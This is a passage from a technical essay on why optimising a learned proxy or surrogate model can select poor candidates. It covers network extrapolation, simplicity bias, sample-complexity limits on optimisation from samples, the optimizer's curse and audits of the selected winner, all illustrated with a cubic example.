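Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, for example because the researchers rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, the networks' predictions often moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for a network trained with squared error is the average outcome in the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets, three ways of measuring error during training, and convolutional networks and transformers.

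Their explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with the patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mainly from the constants that each layer adds, which together give roughly the average answer.

In one experiment, a network learned to predict the reward for giving a picture each of ten labels or for abstaining. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. A label chosen at random therefore earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As the pictures became noisier, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstained more often. A proxy that behaved like this in the tail would be fairly safe to optimise, because unfamiliar candidates would receive mediocre scores and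 the search would not select them.

However, Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a network err. An optimiser that follows the gradient of a proxy constructs its candidates in much the same way. Rotated digits show what a network does with unfamiliar inputs that nobody chose for their scores, whereas a search selects inputs with high scores.

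Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, suggest how the two patterns could fit together. According to their analysis, when inputs have very many dimensions, a wide ReLU network's output may be nearly constant over a large region of moderately sized inputs, most of it outside the training distribution. The output grows linearly for much larger inputs. A blurred photograph would fall in the first region, and a design with one measurement far beyond the recorded range may fall in the second.

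Ziomek and colleagues also proved that including a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps its expected prediction within a fixed bound for every input. Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Without it, the expected prediction grows without limit for some datasets as inputs move away from the data. Transformers normally include layer normalisation or a close variant. In tests on one-dimensional curves, ordinary networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

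Ziomek and colleagues then trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms to predict a measure of structural similarity, and tested them on larger ones. R² for the larger proteins was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without, though on smaller proteins the two did about equally well (0.60 and 0.58). So levelling off can improve accuracy as well as prevent absurd predictions. They add that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, since some trends do continue.

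A proxy that levels off avoids runaway scores, but it can still be wrong. Suppose that in the cubic example a network learned the goal up to its peak and then stayed at 1.72. Points past the peak would score the same as the peak, so the search would neither favour nor avoid them. A candidate at x = 4.86 would tie with the best one, although its true value is −0.89.

### When extrapolation works

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, show that a learned model can still be useful beyond its data when the function being learned is very smooth. Earlier theory typically bounded the error outside the training distribution by the error inside it plus a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions. Collecting more data does not reduce this penalty, so these bounds could never show the error falling to zero.

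Adcock and colleagues assume that the target is holomorphic, a strong form of smoothness that many solutions of physical equations have. The training inputs fill a box from −1 to 1 in every variable, and the model has to predict everywhere in a larger box from −ω to ω. With m noise-free examples, the worst error in the larger box shrinks at a rate of

(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

where p lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller p means faster learning. The main condition is

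(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here B adds up how rough the function may be in each variable, and ε is a fixed allowance. The condition quickly becomes stricter as the box widens. With p = 1/2, widening the box by 10% multiplies B by 2.8 and doubling it multiplies B by 51, so the function must be about 18 times smoother for the larger extension than for the smaller one. The extension can be much greater in variables that affect the function only weakly.

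In experiments, one network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another learned to solve the equations of fluid flow. Both became more accurate outside their training range with more training examples, but they improved more slowly there than inside it.

The goal in the cubic example is perfectly smooth, yet the straight line still fails. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns model classes that become richer as the data grow. In its simplest form, these are polynomials with up to m/log⁴ m terms. For neural networks, the theorem covers a family built to imitate such polynomials, which differs somewhat from the networks developers train. The theorem also fixes the larger box in advance, but an optimiser that follows the proxy's gradient stays inside such a box only if it is constrained to.

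### Simplicity bias

Even within the range of the data, a flexible network tends to learn a simple function. This simplicity bias helps explain why networks with more parameters than examples work at all. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied it in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The researchers trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴, or about 20 billion billion, functions that fit the training data perfectly. A function picked at random from these does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

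The networks did much better than that when the target was simple. Mingard and colleagues set the parameters at random, before any training, and recorded which functions resulted. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how far the list of its outputs can be compressed. This almost exactly offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. After training, networks with ordinary starting values typically learned a function simpler than the target. Networks with much more widely spread starting values learned functions more complex than the target and made more errors on simple targets.

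A network with many parameters can thus still learn too simple a function, and adding more parameters may not fix this. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that larger networks often also have this bias toward simplicity, and that deep transformers typically learn low-order interactions between inputs before higher-order ones. This is similar to fitting the linear term first and the cubic term later, if at all.

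Whether the bias is a fault depends on the task. Earlier work traced it to ReLUs, so Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a training procedure to design a replacement for the ReLU on each dataset. The replacements improved image classification little, and those that started out as ReLUs stayed close to them. On the same images, ReLU networks were less accurate when they had to predict a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, and the replacements helped by producing more complex functions. They also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. Engineering surrogates usually predict a number, often from a table of measurements, so the bias is probably more of a problem for them than for image classifiers.

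Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when a learner moves from a simple function to a complex one. They treat learning as data compression. A function costs L bits to describe, and each of the N examples then costs D extra bits because the function's predictions are imperfect. The learner ends up with the function that has the lowest total, L + N·D. If function 2 is more complex than function 1 but predicts better, the learner switches to it once

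N > (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

In the cubic example, with measurement noise of standard deviation 1, including the cubic term saves about 0.011 bits per example. If the term takes 20 bits to describe, including it reduces the total description length only after about 1,850 examples. The saving is averaged over the training distribution, so it barely reflects the harm that omitting the term does in the tail.

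Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to judge whether the digit in a coloured image was large or small. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while shape was a reliable one. Some tests added watermarks at the edge of the image, which were highly predictive but hard to learn and specific to the training conditions. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched features much as the theory predicts. With little data, the bias towards simple functions led the networks to use colour rather than shape. In the watermark tests, the same bias kept them from relying on the watermarks until there were enough examples. A bias towards simplicity can therefore either cause or prevent failure outside the training distribution.

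Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a theorem connects simplicity with good predictions on new cases for classes of models, but that none does so for an individual fitted function. They are objecting to researchers who present simplicity bias as a form of Occam's razor, which would seem to justify trusting the simpler continuation. Anyone who trusts it for that reason tacitly assumes that the truth about the world is simple in the same sense as the function.

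What counts as simple also depends on the learner. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a forecasting network already trained on other data, a stretch of the sine function and asked it to continue. Its error was only 9% of the sine's average size, much smaller than that of a network trained from scratch. When they gave it the degree-9 polynomial over the same interval, it again continued with something close to a sine wave, and its error was 99.8%.

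## How limited data leave the tail undetermined

The straight line in the cubic example failed even though the modeller had unlimited data without noise. Real data sets are finite and noisy, and they have the fewest points where an optimiser tends to end up. A sample of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution contains on average 159 points above 1, 23 above 2 and 1.35 above 3. About one such sample in four has no point above 3, and only about one in 32 has a point above 4. The best of 1,000 new candidates typically lies near 3.24, and a training set of 1,000 examples contains on average less than one example that far out.

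### Estimating the cubic term

Suppose the goal is x − 0.05x³, and the modeller knows its form (a constant plus a linear and a cubic term) but not its coefficients. The modeller estimates the three coefficients from N examples, whose recorded outcomes contain normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The difficulty is that x³ looks a lot like a straight line over most of the data. For a standard normal variable, the best straight-line imitation of x³ is 3x, and only the remainder, x³ − 3x, provides evidence about the cubic coefficient. This remainder averages zero. Since x², x⁴ and x⁶ average 1, 3 and 15, its average square is 15 − 6 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 6. The standard error of the coefficient, which is the typical size of its estimation error, is the noise divided by the square root of N times this number. With 100 examples it is

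1 / √(100 × 6) = 0.041

The true coefficient is −0.05, only 1.22 standard errors from zero. A significance test at the 5% level keeps a term if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Sampling error must therefore move the estimate at least another 0.74 standard errors farther from zero, which happens about 23% of the time. In about 11% of samples, the estimate has the wrong sign, so the fitted curve bends upward in the tail. With 1,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.013, and the test keeps the term about 97% of the time.

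These calculations use averages over the whole distribution, and a typical sample of 100 points gives a somewhat less precise estimate of the cubic coefficient. A point at x = 3 adds 18², or 324, to the sum that determines this precision, while a point at x = 1 or x = 2 adds only 4. The expected sum for 100 points is 600. Points more than 3 from zero make up 0.27% of the distribution but contribute about 35% of that expected sum. About three samples in four contain no such point, and in those the standard error is closer to 0.051, which is as large as the coefficient.

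The uncertainty about the whole fitted curve follows from the same calculation. If one writes the curve as a constant, a multiple of x and a multiple of x³ − 3x, the errors in the three coefficients are independent of each other, and their variances are 1/N, 1/N and 1/(6N). The standard error of the curve at x is therefore

√( (1 + x² + (x³ − 3x)²/6) / N )

| x | Points above x in a sample of 1,000 | Goal G(x) | Standard error, N = 100 | Standard error, N = 1,000 |
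|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 23 | 1.60 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.68 |

With 100 examples, the data determine the curve well at x = 1. At x = 4, a 95% interval around the true value runs from about −3.4 to 5.0, so the data are hardly enough to tell a disastrous candidate from an excellent one. The cubic coefficient accounts for 96% of the variance at x = 4.

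Predictions from a straight line fitted to the same 100 examples appear far more certain. The line's standard error at x is √((1 + x²)/N), or 0.41 at x = 4, where it predicts 3.4 on average. A modeller who trusts the line would report an interval of roughly 2.6 to 4.2 for a candidate whose true value is 0.8. The interval is narrow because assuming a straight-line relation lets the many examples near zero determine the prediction at x = 4.

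### Why scarce data favour the simpler form

Leaving out the cubic term adds 0.015 to the average squared error over the training distribution, while estimating it from N examples adds 1/N. With fewer than about 67 examples, the straight line therefore predicts better on average, even though its form is wrong. With 100 examples the cubic is better, but only by 0.005, compared with a noise variance of 1. Detecting a difference that small reliably would typically take more than 10,000 held-out cases. A modeller who relies on held-out error or a significance test will therefore often choose the line, which is reasonable if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

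The term passes the test only if its estimate is at least 0.08 in size, more than one and a half times the true size. This exaggeration does little harm here, far less than leaving the term out. With a coefficient of −0.08 and the other terms at their expected values, the fitted curve peaks at x = 2.13, where the goal is 1.65, slightly below its maximum of 1.72.

The preference for simple forms also appears when a program searches over formulas of many kinds. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known formulas, added noise, and had a program look for the formula that gave the shortest joint description of the data and itself. A more complicated formula takes longer to write down, and by the usual approximation each additional parameter also lengthens the description by ½ log N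 nats, where N is the number of examples. With 100 examples of one test formula and little noise, the true formula always gave the shortest description. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6, other formulas began to give shorter descriptions on some data sets, and above 2 they did so on nearly all of them. Above about 3, most of the formulas the program rated as plausible were trivial or very simple, such as a constant.

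No cleverer method could have done better in these cases, because the true formula was no longer the most plausible one given the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues derived an approximate upper limit on the noise at which a formula remains learnable:

√( V·N / (2Δ + (k − 1) log N) )

Here V is the variance of the true function over the range of the data, k is the function's number of parameters, and Δ is the number of extra nats needed to write it down, compared with a trivial formula. The limit rises with N, so enough data can overcome any fixed amount of noise. In the same comparison between the straight line and the cubic, with no penalty for the more complicated formula, the cubic scores better on average only with more than about 400 examples.

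The program's predictions were close to optimal both when it found the true formula and when noise made the formula impossible to find. They were noticeably worse only in the transition between the two. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues drew their test cases from the same range as the training data, so this result is reassuring only for prediction within that range. The wrong formula can give near-optimal predictions there, but a search that leaves the range depends on having the right one.

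*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) also favors simple models, without appealing to overfitting. Its method chooses the prior over a model's parameters to maximize the information the experiment can provide about them. When data are finite, this prior puts all its probability on a simpler part of the model, because the data cannot resolve finer differences. Limited data therefore often lead to an overly simple model.

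### Learnable on average

In the cubic example, ten times as much data repairs most of the damage. This is not true in general. Computer scientists have proved that, for some important classes of functions, a reasonable number of examples can be enough to learn a function accurately but not to find its best point.

The standard definition of accurate learning is probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. Examples arrive independently from some distribution D. A class of functions is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm which, for every function f in the class, every D and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1, returns a function f̃ such that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

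average of |f̃(x) − f(x)| over D ≤ ε

provided the number of examples is large enough. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" to ε. The results below also require the number of examples to grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. For instance, n³ is polynomial and 2ⁿ is not.

The definition measures error over the same distribution that supplied the examples. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) asked whether such learning is enough for optimisation. Their optimiser receives polynomially many examples, each with its exact value, and must return one candidate that is nearly as good as the best. It may use any method, with or without a surrogate, and unlimited computing time. An impossibility result in this setting therefore comes from missing information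 rather than slow algorithms or bad training.

### A hidden set of good elements

The simplest proof concerns minimisation, where lower values are better. Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, consider functions that give a value to every subset S of n elements. Somebody has secretly marked √n of the elements as good. If S lacks even one good element, its value is

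f(S) = 1/2 + |S|/(2n)

where |S| is the number of elements in S. If S contains all the good elements, its value drops to b/(2n), where b is the number of other elements in it. The best choice is exactly the good set, which has a value of zero.

When n = 10,000, 100 elements are good. If each example is a random subset that includes each element independently with probability one half, it contains all 100 good elements with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Even a trillion examples would almost certainly all follow the first formula. A model that uses that formula predicts nearly every new random subset perfectly but contains no information about which elements are good. There are more than 10²⁴¹ possible good sets, and almost all of them would have produced the same data.

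The learner could return the full set, which is certain to contain the good elements, but the 9,900 other elements bring its value to 0.495. The empty set has a value of 0.5. Balkanski and Singer prove that no method can get substantially below 0.5 as n grows. Tossing a coin to choose between the empty set and the full set already guarantees a result within 0.5 of the best value without any data, so the examples are almost useless for this purpose.

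A surrogate can do worse than that. In another of their examples, half of the elements are good, and the learned function swaps the good half with the other half. It still agrees with every example in a typical random sample, because hardly any random subset contains the whole of either half. Its minimum is the wrong half, where it predicts 0 but the true value is 0.75, the average for a random subset.

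The argument so far depends on how the examples are drawn. If they included many very large subsets, the drop in value would be visible and help identify the good elements. Balkanski and Singer prevent this with a second construction, which adds masking elements. A single masking element in a subset hides the difference between good and bad elements. Any subset large enough to reveal the difference almost certainly contains a masking element, unless whoever chose the subset already knew which elements to avoid.

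Functions of this second kind are PAC learnable whatever the distribution. Balkanski and Singer give an algorithm that sorts subsets into three regions and fits a linear formula in each, using a number of examples that grows roughly as n³. Yet whatever distribution the examples come from, no method can get substantially closer to the minimum than a distance of one half unless the number of examples grows exponentially in n^(1/4). Anyone who can look up the value of any subset can minimise these functions easily, because they are submodular and fast algorithms exist for minimising all submodular functions. A function is submodular if adding an element to a large set never raises the value by more than adding it to a smaller set within it.

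### Coverage and convex functions

The best-known result concerns maximum coverage. Suppose a company can advertise at k of n sites, each of which reaches certain people. The value of a set of sites is the number of people that at least one of them reaches, or their total weight if some people matter more than others. If the company knows the value of every set, it can add sites one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most value. This greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

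Coverage functions are also learnable in a multiplicative version of the PAC sense. From polynomially many examples drawn from any distribution, a learner can, with high probability, predict the value of most sets to within any chosen percentage. But Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer proved that no method can guarantee any constant fraction of the maximum from polynomially many examples. For general coverage functions, the best guarantee is no higher than

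n^(−1/5 + ε)

for any constant ε > 0. Ignoring ε and constant factors, this is a tenth for 100,000 sites and shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the number of people is polynomial in n, the limit is 2^(−Ω(√log n)), which shrinks more slowly but still goes to zero. (The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times".)

The proof divides the sites into many groups of k, plus a set of masking sites. In the one good group, the sites reach mostly different people, so the value keeps growing in proportion to the number of sites chosen. In every other group, the sites increasingly reach the same people, so the value levels off. Balkanski and colleagues gave both kinds of group identical values as long as a sample includes only a few sites from each. Samples large enough to include more also contain so many masking sites that those alone reach everyone. A learner may be able to work out the groups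 but cannot tell which one is good.

The good and bad groups are like a straight line and a curve that coincide near zero and separate further out. The result holds even for a company that knows exactly which people each site reaches and lacks only the weights, so the learner's trouble does not come from an overly simple family of functions.

Even convex functions can be hard to optimize from limited data, although they are bowl-shaped and a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, proved that a non-trivial approximation to the optimum generally requires a number of examples exponential in the dimension, even if the function is PAC learnable. For functions with values between 0 and 1, polynomially many examples cannot guarantee a result substantially closer than one half to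 the minimum. They also proved strong lower bounds for functions that curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and for functions whose slope is bounded.

All these theorems are about the worst case. They prove that a class contains functions whose best points the examples do not reveal, and they do so by constructing such functions. The goal that a real reward model or engineering surrogate approximates may be much easier to optimise from examples. Still, the theorems rule out any general guarantee that a model accurate on average is safe to optimise, however good the learning method.

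Additional structure can restore a guarantee. *The Power of Optimization from Samples* gives the exact limit for functions like the coverage functions according to their curvature c, which is the largest share of its stand-alone value that an element can lose when others are already present. With examples drawn uniformly from the permitted sets, *The Power of Optimization from Samples* proves that an algorithm can achieve a fraction

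(1 − c) / (1 + c − c²)

of the maximum, and that none can guarantee more. If elements simply add up, c is zero and the fraction is 1. At c = 0.5 it is 40%, and at c = 0.9 only 9%. The more the elements overlap, the less their contributions in ordinary samples indicate about the best combination.

More informative examples can help too. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) uses examples that show which people a set of sites reaches, not just how many. Under certain assumptions about the distribution of examples, this is enough to choose sites that reach a constant fraction of the maximum number of people.

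### Accuracy along the optimiser's path

Learning a function accurately everywhere is enough to optimise it, but not always necessary. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer point to functions that value a set by its single best element. One can optimise these functions from samples even when recovering them everywhere is impossible.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* therefore proposes a condition between the two, called algorithm-dependent learnability. Suppose an optimiser runs on the learned function f̃. The condition is that, with high probability, every candidate x that it evaluates along the way satisfies

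(1 − β) f(x) ≤ f̃(x) ≤ (1 + β) f(x)

for some β below 1. Errors elsewhere do not matter, because the optimiser never encounters them. The paper proves that this suffices for the greedy algorithm on coverage and similar functions, and for a local search that adds or removes one element at a time.

The greedy algorithm's guarantee depends on the number of elements it selects, k. With k = 10 and no error, the algorithm achieves at least 65% of the maximum. By the paper's formula, an error of β = 1% lowers this guarantee to 59%, and an error of 10% lowers it to 30%. With k = 100, an error of only 1% lowers it to 31%, because each of the hundred choices can be slightly wrong. Selecting more elements therefore requires a more accurate model to keep the same guarantee.

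For gradient descent on a convex function, the relevant accuracy is that of the slope. If the learned gradient differs from the true one by at most ζ at every point the search visits, then after T steps the average of those points has a value that exceeds the minimum by at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

where D is the diameter of the permitted region and G is the largest slope of the true function. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With D = G = 1, ζ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.111, and no amount of further searching brings it below 0.1.

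The cubic example shows the condition's appeal and its drawback. A search that climbs from zero along an accurate curve stops at the peak, x = 2.58, so the model doesn't need to be right at x = 4, but it does need the right slope near the peak, where the true slope falls to zero. With 100 examples, the standard error of the fitted slope is 0.10 at x = 1 and 0.70 at the peak. If the fitted slope at the peak were one standard error too high, the search would continue into the tail.

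The theorems in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* require the true function to be submodular or nearly so, or else convex with a bounded slope. They also require the learned function to be accurate along a path that depends on the learned function itself. The paper does not show that a fixed data set can ensure this accuracy, and for coverage functions, polynomially many examples cannot always do so. If they always gave an error of at most 1/k along the greedy algorithm's path, the formula would guarantee about 30% of the maximum for any k, which would contradict the impossibility theorem.

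The paper also offers a practical method that builds artificial paths from poor designs to better ones within the recorded data and trains a generative model on them. Across five standard design tasks, it had the best average rank of the 25 methods compared, at 3.1. However, the paper describes the link between its theorems and this method as motivational, because the real optimiser's path is unknown when training begins.

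Another option is to judge the optimiser against a weaker benchmark. According to the same paper, earlier work by Rosenfeld and colleagues used the best candidate in a sampled subset instead of the best of all possible candidates. Under this benchmark, a class of functions can be optimised from samples if and only if it is learnable in the multiplicative PAC sense. The impossibility results therefore depend on comparing the optimiser's choice with candidates that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

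## Why good average accuracy does not protect the selected candidate

Few modellers can tell whether their goal resembles the functions in the impossibility theorems. They usually measure a surrogate's R² or average error on held-out examples and, if the result is good, let an optimiser choose the candidate with the highest score. But that choice depends on the surrogate's errors on its few highest-ranked candidates, which carry almost no weight in the average.

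Let x̂ be the winner, the candidate with the highest proxy value, and x* the candidate with the highest goal value. Since M(x̂) is at least as large as M(x*), the goal value lost by choosing the winner satisfies

G(x*) − G(x̂) ≤ [G(x*) − M(x*)] + [M(x̂) − G(x̂)]

The first bracket is how much the proxy underestimates the best candidate, and the second is how much it overestimates the selected candidate. The second is the main danger in a large search, because an inflated score makes a candidate more likely to be selected.

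### High accuracy and the worst choice

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the winner is the worst candidate available. In their construction, half of N candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it gives one worthless candidate a score slightly above 1, for example 1.1. Then

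R² = 1 − 4 × 1.1² / N

R² is 0.995 for 1,000 candidates and 0.999995 for a million, but the winner is worthless in both cases. Conversely, if two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate scores them 0 and 10, R² is −161 but the surrogate selects the better one.

Two surrogates with the same mean squared error can also pick candidates of very different value. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. The first surrogate is wrong by 1, up or down, on every candidate, so its mean squared error is 1. It scores the best candidate at least 9 and the others at most 1, so it picks the best one. The second surrogate is exactly right on 999 candidates and overrates one worthless candidate by 31.6. Its mean squared error is also about 1, but it picks the worthless candidate.

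A surrogate's choice depends on the order of its scores. Ma and Zhao prove that the choice is within ε of the best in every possible pool of candidates if and only if the surrogate gives the better candidate a higher score whenever two candidates differ in goal value by more than ε. This condition is demanding because it covers every pool. In any particular large pool, an ordering mistake matters only if it affects which candidate comes first.

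### Optimism from noise alone

The errors in these examples are in the worst possible places, but selection also produces optimism when errors are purely random. Suppose that the errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Ma and Zhao prove that the proxy then overrates the winner of N candidates on average by at most

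σ√(2 ln(N + 1)) ≤ 2σ√(ln N)

For N = 1,000, ln N is 6.91, so the simpler bound on the right is 5.26σ and the tighter one on the left is 3.72σ. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the winner's prediction is too high by 3.24σ on average. For example, if a surrogate for material strength has a typical error of 10 megapascals, its prediction for the winner of 1,000 equally strong materials will be about 32 megapascals too high on average, even though its prediction for a randomly chosen material is correct on average.

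The effect grows slowly, from 1.54σ with 10 equally good candidates to 4.86σ with a million. Ma and Zhao also derive a lower bound for this case, which confirms that growth proportional to √(ln N) is unavoidable. Their upper bound holds even if the errors are correlated.

Decision analysts know this effect as the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*. Someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the highest estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The size of the disappointment depends on how much the options really differ. Take three options whose true values are equally spaced, with normal errors of standard deviation 1:

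| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader found that the original simulation was wrong. It had given a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. When the options differ clearly, luck seldom decides which one wins, so it adds little to the winner's estimate.

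Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper published a year after theirs, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates how much the options vary and pulls extreme estimates towards the average accordingly.

Suppose that goal values follow a standard normal distribution and that the proxy adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that R² is 0.75. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of 3.62 and an average goal value of 2.90. Multiplying every score by 0.8 removes this average overestimate but doesn't change which candidate wins. The winner is still a good choice, since the highest goal value among the 1,000 candidates averages 3.24. With a million candidates, the winner's average goal value rises to 4.35.

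### Errors that grow with the score

The straight line fitted to the cubic goal has an R² of 0.98, much better than this noisy proxy's, and its errors also average zero over the training distribution. Their typical size (root mean square) is 0.12. But the line is 1.22 too high at the typical winner of 1,000 candidates, ten times that size, and 5.0 too high at the typical winner of a million, about 41 times that size. For sub-Gaussian errors with the same root mean square, the bound would be about 3.7 times that size with 1,000 candidates and 5.3 times with a million.

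The theorem about noise doesn't cover this case, because the line's error contains x³, and the cube of a normal variable has a much heavier tail than the variable itself. The error is also fixed for a given x, and it is largest where the scores are highest. Multiplying all scores by 0.8 would leave the same candidate in first place, and its goal value would still be −0.89.

The ordinary optimizer's curse is therefore regressional Goodhart. Imprecise estimates are enough to cause it, and when the noise is normally distributed and independent of the goal, selecting harder still improves the goal on average. Harder selection makes the goal worse only when the error grows faster than the score. In the cubic example this happens beyond x = 2.58, because the line is systematically wrong in the tail.

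### Rare defects and the winner audit

A systematic error may affect so few candidates that an ordinary test misses it. Suppose that the surrogate overrates a fraction p of candidates by more than some tolerance τ. If a pool contains N independently drawn candidates, the probability that the winner is one of the overrated ones is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The bound holds because an overrated candidate can be selected only if the pool contains one. Ma and Zhao show that the probability of selecting an overrated candidate reaches 1 − (1 − p)^N when the overrated candidates score above all the others, since a single one in the pool is then enough. In a pool of 1,000, this probability is 9.5% if the defect affects one candidate in 10,000, close to Np = 10%, and 63% if it affects one in 1,000. A random test set of 1,000 candidates would probably contain no example of the rarer defect. But if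 the overrated candidates have low scores even after the inflation, they are never selected and the defect is harmless.

Testing random candidates is thus an inefficient way to check a surrogate that will choose from large pools. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of winners from pools of 100 are overrated requires showing that p is at most about 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 evaluations without a defect at 95% confidence. Ma and Zhao's alternative is to repeat the selection, each time drawing 100 new candidates, letting the surrogate choose one, and evaluating only that one. About 300 rounds are enough if no overrated winner turns up, because each round directly tests whether a winner is overrated.

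This audit checks whether the winner's score is accurate, but a winner with an accurate score may still be much worse than another candidate in its pool. A second version of the audit therefore compares each winner with a fresh random candidate, which takes two evaluations per round. If the fresh candidate is better by more than ε in a fraction q of rounds, the probability that a pool contains a candidate that much better than its winner is at most about Nq. This guarantee requires far more evaluations, at least 5,990 for pools of 100, a failure rate of at most 10% and 95% confidence. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

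The second version can also be too strict. A fresh candidate is sometimes better than everything in the pool, so even a perfect surrogate's winner can lose to it. On one artificial problem with several almost equally good peaks, the bound on the failure rate stayed near 73% for a surrogate that matched the true value everywhere and so never failed. Both versions apply only to the tested surrogate and candidate source, so retraining the surrogate or changing the source requires a new audit.

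### Experiments with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three problems for which every candidate's true value was available. The first has 1,152 settings for a gradient-boosting model that makes predictions from diabetes data, and the second has 576 settings for a support-vector classifier on breast-cancer data. They trained and evaluated a model with each of these settings. The third is NAS-Bench-201, a public benchmark that records the image-classification accuracy of 15,625 neural-network architectures.

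Ma and Zhao then fitted 432 surrogates of six types, including random forests, nearest-neighbour models and ridge regression, which is a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients. They trained half of the surrogates on a representative sample of candidates and the rest only on candidates from the worse half, as often happens when people look for designs better than any on record. They used each surrogate to pick winners from pools of 100 candidates and measured how much goal value this lost compared with the best candidate in the pool.

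The table gives the rank correlations between this loss and two possible warning signs, R² and the comparison of winners with fresh candidates. A value of 1 means that ranking the surrogates by the warning sign gives exactly the same order as ranking them by loss.

| Problem and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
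| Gradient boosting, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| NAS-Bench-201, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| NAS-Bench-201, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

R² was a reasonable guide on the gradient-boosting problem and a poor one on NAS-Bench-201, and you cannot tell from R² alone which case applies. The audit's lead with many rounds is weaker evidence in its favor because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, the audit then comes close to simulating the outcome it is supposed to predict. The 120-round column is the fairer comparison, and the audit still did better than R² there in all six conditions.

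The share of overrated candidates in random samples was an even worse guide to whether the winner would be overrated. On the support-vector problem, two ridge models fitted by the same procedure overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. In pools of 1,000, the winner was never overrated with the first model and always overrated with the second. On the gradient-boosting problem, random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to a third of random candidates but almost none of their winners in large pools.

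On NAS-Bench-201, the linear formula overrated 95% of winners from pools of 100 and all winners from pools of 1,000, even when its training sample was representative. Ma and Zhao attribute this to systematically overoptimistic extrapolation. On the gradient-boosting problem, the dangerous ridge fits, unlike the safe ones, gave their highest scores to candidates far from the training data or predicted a value for the winner well above any in that data. The second sign ranked a dangerous fit above a safe one 99.6% of the time. Neither sign worked for boosted trees, which cannot continue a straight line beyond the data, although only seven of the 60 tree fits were dangerous. These results support the claim that an overly simple formula can cause extremal failures, but also show that more flexible models can fail in other ways.

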